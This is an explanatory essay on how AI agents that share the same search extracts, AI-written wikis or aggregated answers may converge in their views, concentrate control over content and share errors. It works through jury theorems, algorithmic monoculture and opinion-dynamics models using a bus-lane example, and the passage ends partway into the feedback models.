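# When many AI agents rely on the same summaries: effects on diversity of views, control over content, and shared error

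## What shared summaries are and the three questions they raise

A shared summary is a short account that a person or system makes once and many readers use in place of the original documents. News agency dispatches and encyclopedia articles are examples. Many readers are now AI agents, which are language models that take several steps by themselves, such as searching, reading and acting, to complete a task. Agents are already the main users of the web by volume, according to Exa's *Dynamic Highlights* (2026), a product announcement from a company that sells search to agents.

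Agents work from condensed text largely because full documents are long. Models process text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than words, and developers pay for each token. Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. An agent that read every relevant paper in full would soon run out of money and room for more text.

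A primary source is an original document, dataset or first-hand report. An intermediary is a person or system that selects and condenses source material for the reader. Reliance on intermediaries raises three questions: whether agents that share a summary reach more similar conclusions, who decides what the summary contains, and whether one error in it can mislead them all.

### From the primary source to the agent's answer

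Suppose a city opens a bus lane, and a year later someone asks an agent whether the lane cut journey times. The primary sources are the transport authority's eighty-page evaluation, its table of timings, and the reporting of two local newspapers. Before the agent answers, people or systems make a series of inclusion decisions, which are choices about what goes into the text the agent reads.

The agent could try to answer without looking anything up. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, distinguish between training, the text a model learns from before its release, and retrieval, the documents a system looks up while answering. Training is unlikely to help much with a recent local bus lane, and it seems to contribute little to some broader types of question too. In *AX is the New AEO* (2026), a study of agents answering questions about businesses, training knowledge supplied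 only 7–10% of the finished text, whether or not agents could easily use the business's website. When the website was easy for agents to use, 78% of the answer came from the business's own pages and 12% from web search. When it wasn't, 58% came from the business's pages and 25% from web search. Training might well supply a larger share of the answer for questions about textbook knowledge.

With retrieval, publishers make the first decision about what can be included. A crawler is a program that copies web pages, and a site's robots.txt file asks named crawlers to avoid certain pages but can't enforce this. OpenAI runs one crawler for training, GPTBot, and another for search, OAI-SearchBot, and sites can refuse either one separately. Sites that refuse the search crawler don't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as navigational links. On 14 July 2026, 39 of the 70 large publishers in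 FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies* fully blocked GPTBot, and 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot. Those 70 are not a representative sample, but *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, also shows more publishers blocking the training crawler (38.1% of 504) than the search crawler (20.0%). If one of the two local newspapers blocks the search crawler, its reporting won't reach ChatGPT's search answers by crawling, but it may still reach them through a paid, licensed feed. Many such deals are covered by confidentiality agreements, so outsiders often can't tell whether it does.

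The next choice is where to search, and the agent may make it alone. In *Who Decides What the AI Sees?*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2026) describes connecting several academic search tools to one model and repeatedly giving it the same prompt. The model's choice of tool varied, but it consistently ignored his library's own search, even when that was the most logical choice. This was one person's informal trial, but it shows that the choice of tool affects which documents can be included before any are ranked.

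A search engine answers from an index, its stored copy of the pages it has crawled, so an agent can't use that engine to find a page that isn't in the index. There may be few indexes to choose from. Brave counts only three independent indexes of global scale in the Western world and describes other providers as scrapers. Brave has a commercial interest in this claim because it owns an index and sells access to it. But if the claim is even roughly right, search services with different names often draw on the same stored pages.

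The search tool then ranks the results. The tool in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of research agents, returns at most ten per query, which is a typical limit. If the authority's evaluation ranks eleventh, behind ten articles about the political row over the lane, the agent will miss it unless it searches again.

Then a system extracts passages from the pages that ranked well. According to Brave's documentation, its system splits each top page into chunks, ranks them with an in-house model, and fills the response up to a token limit that the customer can set. Exa instead joins all the retrieved pages into one long document, and a model picks words from the whole, cutting the text by 95% on average and leaving out some pages entirely. For the bus lane, the selecting model has to decide whether to keep the sentence with the average time saved, and whether to keep the caveat forty pages later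 that nobody timed the evening buses.

Extraction keeps the source's wording, whereas condensing replaces it. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, looks up a web page, it usually sends a question about the page to a separate model call, which reads the page and returns an answer. The agent sees only that answer, which Anthropic warns can omit anything the agent did not ask about. An agent that asks for the average saving may learn nothing about evenings. Anthropic's fetch tool for outside developers instead retrieves the full text, though it may come from an outdated stored copy. The tool's newer version also lets the model write code that filters a page before reading it.

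The agent makes the last decisions about what to include as it reads, by choosing which results to open, how far to go and when to stop. *OpenResearcher* (2026) criticises agents that only search, because they depend on incomplete snippets, and adds tools for opening a page and finding a phrase in it. *LongSearchEval* (2026) gives a sense of how much ordinary tools do, because it removes snippets, relevance scores and summaries. Its agents get titles, addresses and domain names, then read raw text in slices of at most 5,000 characters.

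Agents can work well from shortened text. In *CORE* (2026), agents that received only the most relevant snippet of each passage answered more accurately than two rival systems, across three models and three benchmarks. All three benchmarks used fixed collections of documents and questions with a reference answer, conditions that make it easiest for a model to select what is relevant. Those questions resemble "Did the lane save time?" but not "Was it worth building?"

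### The condensed texts agents read now

The search extract is the most common part of the chain above, and Exa's highlights are a current example. The service makes a new extract for each query rather than one for many readers. But the agents share the index, the ranking and the model that selects the text, so two agents that send the same query to the same service should get much the same text. Extracts are also cheaper than full text, for which the search company You.com charges an extra $1.00 per 1,000 pages, according to its notice *Extraction Parameter for POST /v1/search*.

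An agent can also buy a finished AI answer and start from another model's conclusion. Brave sells these answers to developers alongside its extracts, and attaches the web results that support each one.

AI-written encyclopedias offer every reader the same page. The best known is Grokipedia, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Klonick and DiResta report that other AI systems already cite it.

Finally, some systems compute a wiki or a tree of summaries in advance for a whole body of documents. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) traces the current popularity of this approach to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who proposed that a model compile the raw material once into linked pages and that all later questions go to those pages instead of the originals. One public example is DeepWiki, which holds documentation of software projects. Cognition's *DeepWiki MCP Server* lets any agent read it or ask it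 questions, free and without a login. It covers only the projects in its index, and Cognition invites owners to add theirs, so inclusion depends partly on which owners apply. *SearchWiki* (2026) describes a tree in which an agent reading a company's annual report, for example, can read a summary of the document, then of a part, then of a section, before it opens the raw pages.

Unlike a model that writes an extract for a known question, the compiler of a wiki has to select material in advance and guess what later readers will want. A bad guess stays in the wiki for all of them. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), which tests agents on a 709-page wiki, describes the design instinct behind such systems as "less context is cheaper and no worse".

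Results so far are mixed on the "no worse" part. In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) built a wiki of linked pages at Tencent and compared it with seven other methods on questions that require several facts in sequence. Their wiki came first on all three public question sets. RAPTOR, a method that clusters passages and summarises them into a tree, did worse than plain retrieval of passages on one of the harder sets, with an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) of 0.522 against 0.611. Ming and colleagues suspect that summaries of summaries lose exact names and relations. But on another set, RAPTOR beat plain retrieval by 0.801 to 0.764. Most of the faults they detected in their own wiki were broken links and malformed references, but they also found unsupported facts and pages that contradict each other.

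### Narrowing, control and fragility

Arguments about shared summaries often conflate three claims, any of which can be true while the other two are false. Narrowing is the claim that agents' conclusions become more alike. Control is the claim that only a few parties decide what agents can read. Fragility is the claim that one fault reaches every agent.

Agents' views can narrow even when nobody controls the material and no error is shared. Suppose a thousand agents each read a different summary of a bus lane's effects, and each summary's author timed the buses separately. If the lane saves four minutes, nearly all the agents will conclude that it saves about four minutes, but a mistake by one author will mislead only one agent.

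A single company could choose everything the agents read but send each agent a different batch of original documents, picked by several separately built programs. The company would control all the content, but the agents' conclusions would still vary with their batches, and a forged document would mislead only the agents that received it. If the company used one program for every agent, as is presumably more common, the system would also be fragile.

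Fragility can arise without a company. For example, thousands of independent services might use the same free program to turn PDFs into text. This would be a small case of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm or algorithms built from the same parts. If a bug in the program dropped the last column of every wide table, every agent that needed that column would lack it, though nobody had decided to exclude it. The bug would damage all their answers without making the answers alike, because one agent might guess, another might use a newspaper instead, and a third might report that it found no data.

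Keeping the three questions separate helps in interpreting evidence and choosing remedies. Auditors who find that a few sites receive most citations learn something about whose material gets included, but much less about whether agents reach the same conclusions. Adding a tenth search service weakens control only if that service makes its own decisions about what to include. If it buys results from the same index as the other nine, a fault in that index will reach its customers too.

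### Counting diversity

Whether diversity has fallen depends on whether one counts sources, claims, conclusions or topics. Two agents might cite five different news sites but take the same claim from all of them, because every site reprinted one press release. Or both agents might read only the authority's evaluation and reach different conclusions, one concluding from the average that the lane works and the other concluding from the missing evenings that nobody knows whether it does. Ten sources may all cover traffic speed and contain nothing on what happened to the shops.

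Measured diversity also depends on whether one looks at a single agent or at many. Epistemic diversity is the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of answers. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) use a slightly wider definition, the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning, and measure how much of the set of valid answers a model covers. They repeatedly asked ten models for things like a short story about a well-known chemist. In ten attempts, a model named on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid people. Different models tended to name different people, so the models together covered more than any one of them, but still only 2–24% of Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. These figures describe the models' own tendencies rather than the effect of a shared summary.

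The two levels can even move in opposite directions. In *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that AI reduces variety within each specialised field but also puts every field's knowledge into a standard form, which makes it easier to combine across fields. Overall variety could then rise, provided people actively recombine what they get instead of accepting it. The argument is theoretical and depends heavily on that condition.

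Three measures are enough for most questions about sources. Suppose two agents make five citations each. Agent 1 cites site A three times and sites B and C once each. Agent 2 cites site A three times and sites D and E once each. Together they cite A six times and each of the other four sites once.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all sites get equal use towards 1 when one site takes everything. It adds up the differences between all pairs of sites and scales the total:

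$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of citations to site $i$, $n$ is the number of sites and $\bar{x}$ is the mean number of citations. Site A differs from each of the four others by 5, and the sum counts each pair twice, which gives 40. The denominator is $2\times 25\times 2=100$, so $G=0.4$. The maximum $G$ for five sites is 0.8, and this maximum approaches 1 as the number of sites grows.

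The effective number of sources is the number of equally used sources that would give the same spread as the one observed. It is the exponential of the entropy of the shares $p_i$:

$$N=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

One site has a share of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, so the entropy is about 1.23 and $N$ is about 3.4. The five sites are therefore as varied as 3.4 sites used equally. For either agent alone, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, $N$ is about 2.6.

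Pairwise source overlap compares the agents with each other. The simplest version divides the number of sites both cite by the number that at least one cites. Here that is 1 out of 5, or 0.2, which understates how much they have in common, since both rely heavily on A. A weighted version adds up the smaller of the two agents' shares for each site, which gives 0.6.

Two further cases show why no single measure is enough.

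| | Both favour site A | Each cites all five sites once | Agent 1 cites only A, agent 2 only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, both agents together | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Effective number of sources, both together | 3.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Effective number of sources, each agent alone | 2.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Overlap, simple | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap, weighted | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle case, citations are spread evenly, but both agents read the same sites, so an error on any of them reaches both agents. In the right-hand case, the Gini coefficient is at its highest, 0.6, even though the agents share no sites. It would drop to 0 if the three uncited sites were left out. All three measures also treat the sites as separate, but if B, C, D and E all copied their text from A, there would really be only one source.

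### When agreement is wanted

Low diversity is not always a loss. Kirsten and colleagues point out that a standard answer is often the useful one, and that some questions, such as the capital of a country, have only one answer. They are more concerned when people want to explore or compare, or when repeated use by many people concentrates attention on the same few examples. The bus lane example includes both kinds of question. The number of minutes saved at rush hour has one correct value, so agents that disagree about it can't all be right. Whether the lane was worth its cost depends on how one weighs bus passengers against drivers and shopkeepers, so it would be odd if a thousand agents all gave the same answer.

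Even when ten agents agree on four minutes, the strength of that evidence depends on how they got the number. If each worked through the timings separately, the tenth result adds something to the first nine. If all ten read the same extract, the tenth adds almost nothing, because they would agree just as much if the extract were wrong.

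## Models of correlated error and of many deciders using one algorithm

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above one half. The votes are independent, so whether one member is right gives no information about whether another is. Condorcet's jury theorem is that under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and that the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that favours heads. Over many tosses the share of heads settles near the coin's probability of heads, so even a slight bias will almost surely produce a majority of heads.

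The theorem depends heavily on independence, and keeping voters apart doesn't guarantee it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, voters who never influence each other can still have read the same witness report, and a misleading report makes all of them more likely to be wrong. The result is correlated error, the tendency of several judges to be wrong on the same questions. Two AI agents that read the same extract can make correlated errors in the same way, even if they never exchange a message.

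### Jurors who share one body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, built this dependence into Condorcet's model. The facts of the case produce a single body of evidence, which is all the jurors see. For any evidence there is an ideal verdict, which a perfect interpreter would reach without knowing the truth. Each juror reaches the ideal verdict with a probability above one half, and the jurors misinterpret the evidence independently of one another.

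Adding jurors averages out these mistakes, but it can't help when the evidence itself is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose the evidence is misleading in 20% of cases and each juror interprets it ideally 75% of the time. Each juror is then right with probability $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25=0.65$. If a million jurors each had separate evidence, a majority of them would almost never be wrong. If they all share the same evidence, the majority is right 80% of the time, about the same as a majority of seven jurors with separate evidence.

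In most earlier models of dependence, juries still approached Condorcet's limit, only more slowly, provided the correlation was not too high. The limit is lower in Dietrich and List's model because the total evidence is fixed. In the version published under the same title, Dietrich and List (2004) add that if a court sets a strict enough standard of proof, even an arbitrarily large jury may not be able to establish guilt.

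The model suits agents that read one shared summary, even if each reads a different part, because it requires only that everything a juror uses come from the common pool. It suits agents less well if they also consult other documents or rely on what they learned in training.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

Dietrich and List's jurors either share all their evidence or none. For partial dependence there is a simple formula, which is easiest to derive for numerical estimates such as the minutes saved by a bus lane. Suppose $n$ agents each make an estimate whose error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two agents have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

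$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

The average of $m$ fully independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, $m$ is $100/30.7$, or about 3.3. With 1,000 agents it is still about 3.3, because $m$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise $m$ for the original 100 agents to about 9.2. So once a group is moderately large, reducing the correlation between its members raises $m$ far more than adding members does.

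The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes, which depend on more than pairwise correlations. In the jury example above, the correlation between two jurors' correctness is about 0.18, so by the formula a jury of unlimited size is worth 5.7 independent votes, but the true figure was about seven.

### A hundred and one agents and one summary

Suppose 101 agents must decide whether the bus lane saved time. If they work independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose an intermediary offers a summary that is right 80% of the time, and some of the agents adopt its answer.

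| Agents that follow the summary | Average accuracy of one agent | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 40 | 68% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Each agent that switches to the summary becomes more accurate, but the majority vote becomes less accurate. Twenty followers are enough to cause most of this loss. When the summary is wrong, all 20 vote wrong, and 51 of the other 81 agents must be right to outvote them. On average only about 49 are, so the majority is right in roughly a third of these cases. With 40 followers, the independent agents almost never outvote a wrong summary, and the majority is only as accurate as the summary.

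This loss matters only if someone counts the answers as votes. If 101 people each ask their own agent and act on its answer, the summary cuts the average number of wrong answers from about 40 to about 20. But everyone is now wrong on the same questions, so one question in five misleads all 101 people and the rest mislead no one.

Sharing also affects what a group can find out. Suppose 100 documents bear on the bus lane, and each of 20 agents reads ten. If each agent picks its ten at random, the chance that all 20 miss a given document is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so together they read about 88 different documents on average. If they all use the same selection, they read only ten between them. A good selection may well be better than a random one for any single agent, but if the only mention of the evening buses is in a document outside the shared ten, no agent will find it.

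### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

In the voting example, agents follow the summary by assumption. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that choose whether to use a shared ranking. Two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can make its own ranking or use a vendor's, which is more accurate and is the same for every buyer. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

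A small example with made-up numbers shows what can go wrong. One of three candidates is excellent and the other two are useless. A private ranking puts the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The vendor's ranking puts her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The order of the two useless candidates is random. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

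| | The other firm uses the vendor | The other firm ranks privately |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the vendor | 40% | 47.5% |
| This firm ranks privately | 38% | 41.25% |

Each firm does better using the vendor whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring the excellent candidate. If both had ranked privately, each would have had a 41.25% chance. The loss comes from the second hire. When the vendor's first choice is useless, the excellent candidate is next on the list only half the time, whereas a fresh private ranking would place her above the remaining useless candidate 65% of the time. But if only one firm stopped using the vendor, it would lose more when hiring first than it would gain when hiring second, because the vendor's first choice is better than its own.

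Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this result holds more generally. If the errors in rankings meet two conditions, then for any level of private accuracy there is a more accurate shared algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. This requires no unusual shock. The loss was small in their own examples: about 4% in a case with three candidates, while with three firms and four candidates each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. The conditions also don't always hold. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect, and with 15 candidates and a certain type of noise, a firm did better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

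Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, bounded the loss for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. If firms choose freely and no candidate has negative value, they reach at least half the best possible total value.

Their proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement and divides the value of the best arrangement's hires into two parts. The first comes from candidates whom earlier firms have already taken under the actual choices, and the second from candidates who would still be available. If the first part is at least half the value, the firms already have at least half the best total. Otherwise, the second part is more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement and expect to get at least its share of the second part. Since no firm wants to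 switch, the firms together must already be getting at least the value of the second part.

The bound holds only if a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Ordinary random noise satisfies this condition, but systematic bias may not. For example, a summary that reliably favours the weaker of two claims violates it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no limit if the violation is severe enough.

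### Many independent judges, or one judge with many clients

The gap can be much larger when firms have no choice. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) compared a monoculture, where all firms must use one shared estimate of each applicant, with a polyculture, where each firm makes its own. Each estimate is the applicant's true value $v$ plus random noise $X$. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. Under monoculture, an applicant gets a job if $v+X$ is above the cutoff. Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one firm's estimate to be above the cutoff, so they get a job if $v$ plus the largest of the firms' noise values is above a higher cutoff.

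When many firms judge applicants separately, nearly every applicant gets about the same largest noise value, provided extreme errors are rare enough. The noise then cancels out of comparisons between applicants, and almost only the best ones get jobs. This happens even if each firm judges poorly and the shared algorithm is much more accurate. Under monoculture, adding firms does not reduce the error. One advantage of monoculture for applicants is that everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm, because an applicant with one offer has offers from every firm.

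The condition on extreme errors is essential. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) also examines long-tailed noise, in which very large errors are fairly common. The largest impression then carries almost no information about the applicant, and in the limit firms hire at random. Independent judges therefore don't guarantee a good result when one very large overestimate can decide it.

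In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) accept that independent judges bring more information to a market, but they object to the conclusion that monoculture is bad, a worry Raghavan helped to start. They argue that real judges were never independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so replacing them with one algorithm may add less correlation than the models suggest. Separate algorithms are also likely to share errors, since developers train them on overlapping data. Hedden and Raghavan also cite the bound of two, and argue that firms that gain from independent information can go and get it, so a bad monoculture should attract competitors.

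Hedden and Raghavan's most important objection for shared summaries is that a monoculture can contain a polyculture. They simulated 1,000 candidates with normally distributed true values, and gave each firm an estimate with noise half as large as the spread of those values. They compared ordinary monoculture (one noisy estimate for all firms), polyculture (a separate estimate for each), and an "ensemble" monoculture (the average of all the separate estimates, used by every firm). The ensemble hired the best candidates, whether firms hired in sequence or all at once. Polyculture did slightly worse, and ordinary monoculture did worst. Every decision in the ensemble uses all the firms' information, rather than one firm's as in polyculture.

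Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is always practical. Someone would have to collect the opinion of every hiring manager, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. This is less of an obstacle for documents, because an intermediary's job is to condense many sources.

### When a shared summary is like an ensemble

Whether a summary works like the ensemble depends on how many separate sources it pools and how much error the summariser adds. Suppose 16 observers have timed the buses independently, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 minutes. A summariser averages all 16 reports, which reduces the error to 0.5 minutes, but adds its own typical error of 1 minute. The summary's total error is then $\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2}$, or about 1.1 minutes. A single agent is better off with this summary than with one observer's report, which would leave it with an error of about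 2.2 minutes if it also made a typical error of 1 minute in reading the report.

Now suppose 96 agents read the reports themselves, six agents to each report, and someone averages their answers. The observers' errors still contribute 0.5 minutes, but the 96 separate reading mistakes almost cancel out, and the total error is about 0.51 minutes. With the shared summary, averaging 96 answers doesn't help, because they all contain the same mistake.

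So the summary resembles an ensemble when it draws on many sources that really are separate and the summariser adds little error. It is closer to the single noisy judge when it rests on one or two sources, or on ten pages that copied one press release, or when the summariser's own errors dominate, however many sources it read. The unsupported facts that Ming and colleagues found in their wiki are summariser errors. Hedden and Raghavan's ensemble had no such errors, since the simulation averaged all the estimates perfectly.

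A summary can also omit how much its sources disagree. If it gives only the average, an agent can't tell whether the 16 observers nearly agreed or differed by ten minutes. Including the range would take a few tokens and let agents be less confident when the sources disagree.

### Does sharing exclude the same people?

Many critics of monoculture care more about who loses than about average quality. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a shared algorithm as a potential bottleneck, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is an absolute bar instead of a mild preference. When there is only one test, its oversights affect every decision, so the paper argues for using multiple assessments.

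In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether sharing components concentrates failure on the same people. They use "outcome homogenization" to mean that the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the observed rate at which this happens by the rate expected by chance. If two systems each fail 10% of people, both would fail the same person 1% of the time by chance, so an observed rate of 4% gives a score of 4.

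They hypothesized that systems with shared components would fail the same people more often. The evidence on shared training data mostly supported this. They trained models to predict different outcomes, such as employment and health insurance coverage, using either the same people's records or separate random samples. Models trained on the same records usually had higher scores. Error rates were nearly identical in the two groups, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

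The results for shared foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) were mixed. In the image experiments, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suspect that the foundation's much broader training data kept the models from learning the quirks of one small dataset. Keeping the foundation fixed and training only a small classifier on top gave more homogeneous outcomes than retraining the whole model. Sharing a base model is therefore not enough to show that two agents' failures are correlated.

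Hedden and Raghavan think the exclusion objection fails for hiring because if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. With three candidates and two jobs, one candidate always misses out. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether the firms share a ranking (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or rank separately (12 of the 36 possible pairs). Under a shared ranking, the second firm hires the runner-up once the first has hired its favourite, so a candidate rejected by one firm isn't necessarily rejected by both.

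One biased algorithm might put a whole social group last, whereas 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to all do so. Even with separate algorithms, however, candidates can miss out without coming last on any list. If 90 firms each have a different favourite, a candidate whom all 90 rank second gets no job. Hedden and Raghavan concede that monoculture is more dangerous than polyculture if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, though it is less dangerous if none is. They also note that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when it comes from one algorithm.

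This seems right for hiring, but the argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan themselves contrast hiring with film awards. Every jury can honour the same actor, so juries that shared one ranking would leave more actors without an award. The same is true of documents. When 1,000 agents use the same ten pages, those pages are still available to other agents, so no agent has to turn to the eleventh.

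### The problem of exploration

Hedden and Raghavan find one objection perhaps the most compelling, though critics had barely developed it. A system that always picks what looks best may never learn about an option that made a poor first impression. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate's profile, the platform may stop showing it, and then nobody finds out whether the candidate was good.

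The model has two options whose success rates nobody knows. People arrive one at a time and choose whichever option has the better record so far. Under monoculture everyone sees the full record, while under polyculture people belong to separate groups, and each group sees only its own record and a few initial trials known to everyone. If the better option has a run of bad luck, people stop choosing it, so no new data corrects their impression.

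Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to leave society with a record that doesn't show which option is better. Suppose that, given the initial trials, one group has a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. The chance that three independent groups all do so is only 0.8% ($0.2^3$). If at least one group settles on each option, the combined record will contain plenty of data on both, and anyone who looks at all of it can see which is better. As in the voting example, the benefit depends on someone combining the results.

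They also list reasons why the problem may be milder in practice. Large platforms deliberately show some lower-ranked results to learn about them. If users' tastes differ enough, or some users ignore recommendations, that alone can generate the missing data. Hiring also forces some exploration, since firms can't all employ the same person. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture still beat ordinary monoculture. But an ensemble that pooled everyone's initial information was much better than polyculture at choosing good candidates, and about as good at learning who they were.

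For documents, the version with two options seems to fit better, because any number of agents can open the same page. Suppose a search service ranks sources by how useful agents found them, and one local newspaper's first few articles on the bus lane are poor. The service ranks the paper lower, agents stop opening it, and its later, better reporting doesn't improve its record. If five services kept separate records, one would probably still send agents to the paper. The problem would be worse if the agents' own answers became sources for later agents.

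### What changes between hiring and belief

The hiring models depend heavily on scarcity, which information mostly lacks. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, show the effect of scarcity in a simulated freight market where 50 AI agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, agents built on OpenAI's GPT sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier, which was also the most common first choice of agents built on Anthropic's and Google's models. Then that carrier ran out of capacity and raised its price, and the agents spread out. Displaying each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third, while mixing agents from the three companies had no clear effect. A web page doesn't fill up or become more expensive when more agents read it, so nothing comparable would push agents towards the second-best source.

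Hiring firms and people who use agents also have different incentives. A firm that hires second has a selfish reason to want its own ranking, because its competitor has already hired the top candidate on the shared one. A person who asks an agent about a bus lane loses nothing if a million others get the same answer. Independent reading takes that person time and money, and most of the benefit goes to whoever later combines the answers. Investors and journalists are exceptions, since they profit from knowing what others don't. For most other users, Hedden and Raghavan's argument that market forces will limit the damage is much weaker.

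The method of combining answers also matters. In Peng and Garg's market, one very favourable impression gets an applicant a job. A research system that reports every claim its agents find is similar, so one agent's invented fact can end up in the report, and adding agents may make this more likely. A system that takes a majority vote or a median is much less affected by one wild error, but it will discard a true fact that only one agent found.

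Finally, the bound of two applies to the loss of value, and errors can rise by a much larger factor. When all 101 agents switch to the shared summary, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 80%, well within the bound, but its error rate rises about tenfold, from 2% to 20%.

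## Models of feedback and of the incentive to read originals

In the models of monoculture above, each agent gets its evidence once and decides once. Economists have modelled two further things that happen in practice: agents publish answers that other agents later read, and someone has to decide whether the originals are worth reading.

### Beliefs that circulate

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple way for opinions to spread. Everyone starts with a belief about some number, such as the minutes a bus lane saves. In each round, everyone replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, perhaps including themselves. If $p_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s belief in round $t$, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, then

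$$p_i(t+1)=\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)$$

Each agent's weights add up to 1 and never change. If every agent can reach every other, directly or through others, and beliefs don't swap back and forth forever, then all beliefs approach a single value. This consensus is a weighted average of the initial beliefs, and each agent's weight in that average is its influence. An agent is influential if other influential agents listen to it.

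Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied groups of this kind in which everyone starts with an independent, unbiased, noisy estimate of the truth. They proved that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence of any agent shrinks towards zero. If one agent keeps a fixed influence, that share of its initial error stays in the consensus however many others join.

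Suppose every agent gives 10% of its attention to one reference page and spreads the rest evenly over the other agents, while the page's editors revise it each round to match the agents' average view. The page's influence is then about 9%, whether there are a thousand agents or a million. If the editors never revise the page, its influence is 100%, because each round moves the agents a tenth of the way towards the page and nothing moves them back.

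Golub and Jackson's result depends on agents that don't correct for repetition. Such an agent counts a press release five times if it appears on five pages. Ease of reading could help AI agents most here, because they could trace each page back to its source and count the press release once. But this works only if the pages name their sources and the extract includes those names.

### An aggregator that learns from its own readers

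Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to DeGroot's model. This aggregator trains on what people believe and gives them back a single answer. Its training data in round $t$ are a weighted average of current beliefs:

$$m(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t)$$

The training weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. They may be unequal because some groups publish more than others, or because a company deliberately adjusts them. The aggregator's answer $a(t)$ then mixes its previous answer with the new data, and each agent mixes what it hears from others with the aggregator's answer:

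$$a(t+1)=\rho\,a(t)+(1-\rho)\,m(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1)=(1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)+\beta_i\,a(t)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is agent $i$'s reliance on the aggregator. The refresh parameter $\rho$ is the share of the old answer that the aggregator keeps, so a low $\rho$ means fast updating. The learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and the plain average of all agents' original signals, which is the best estimate from those signals.

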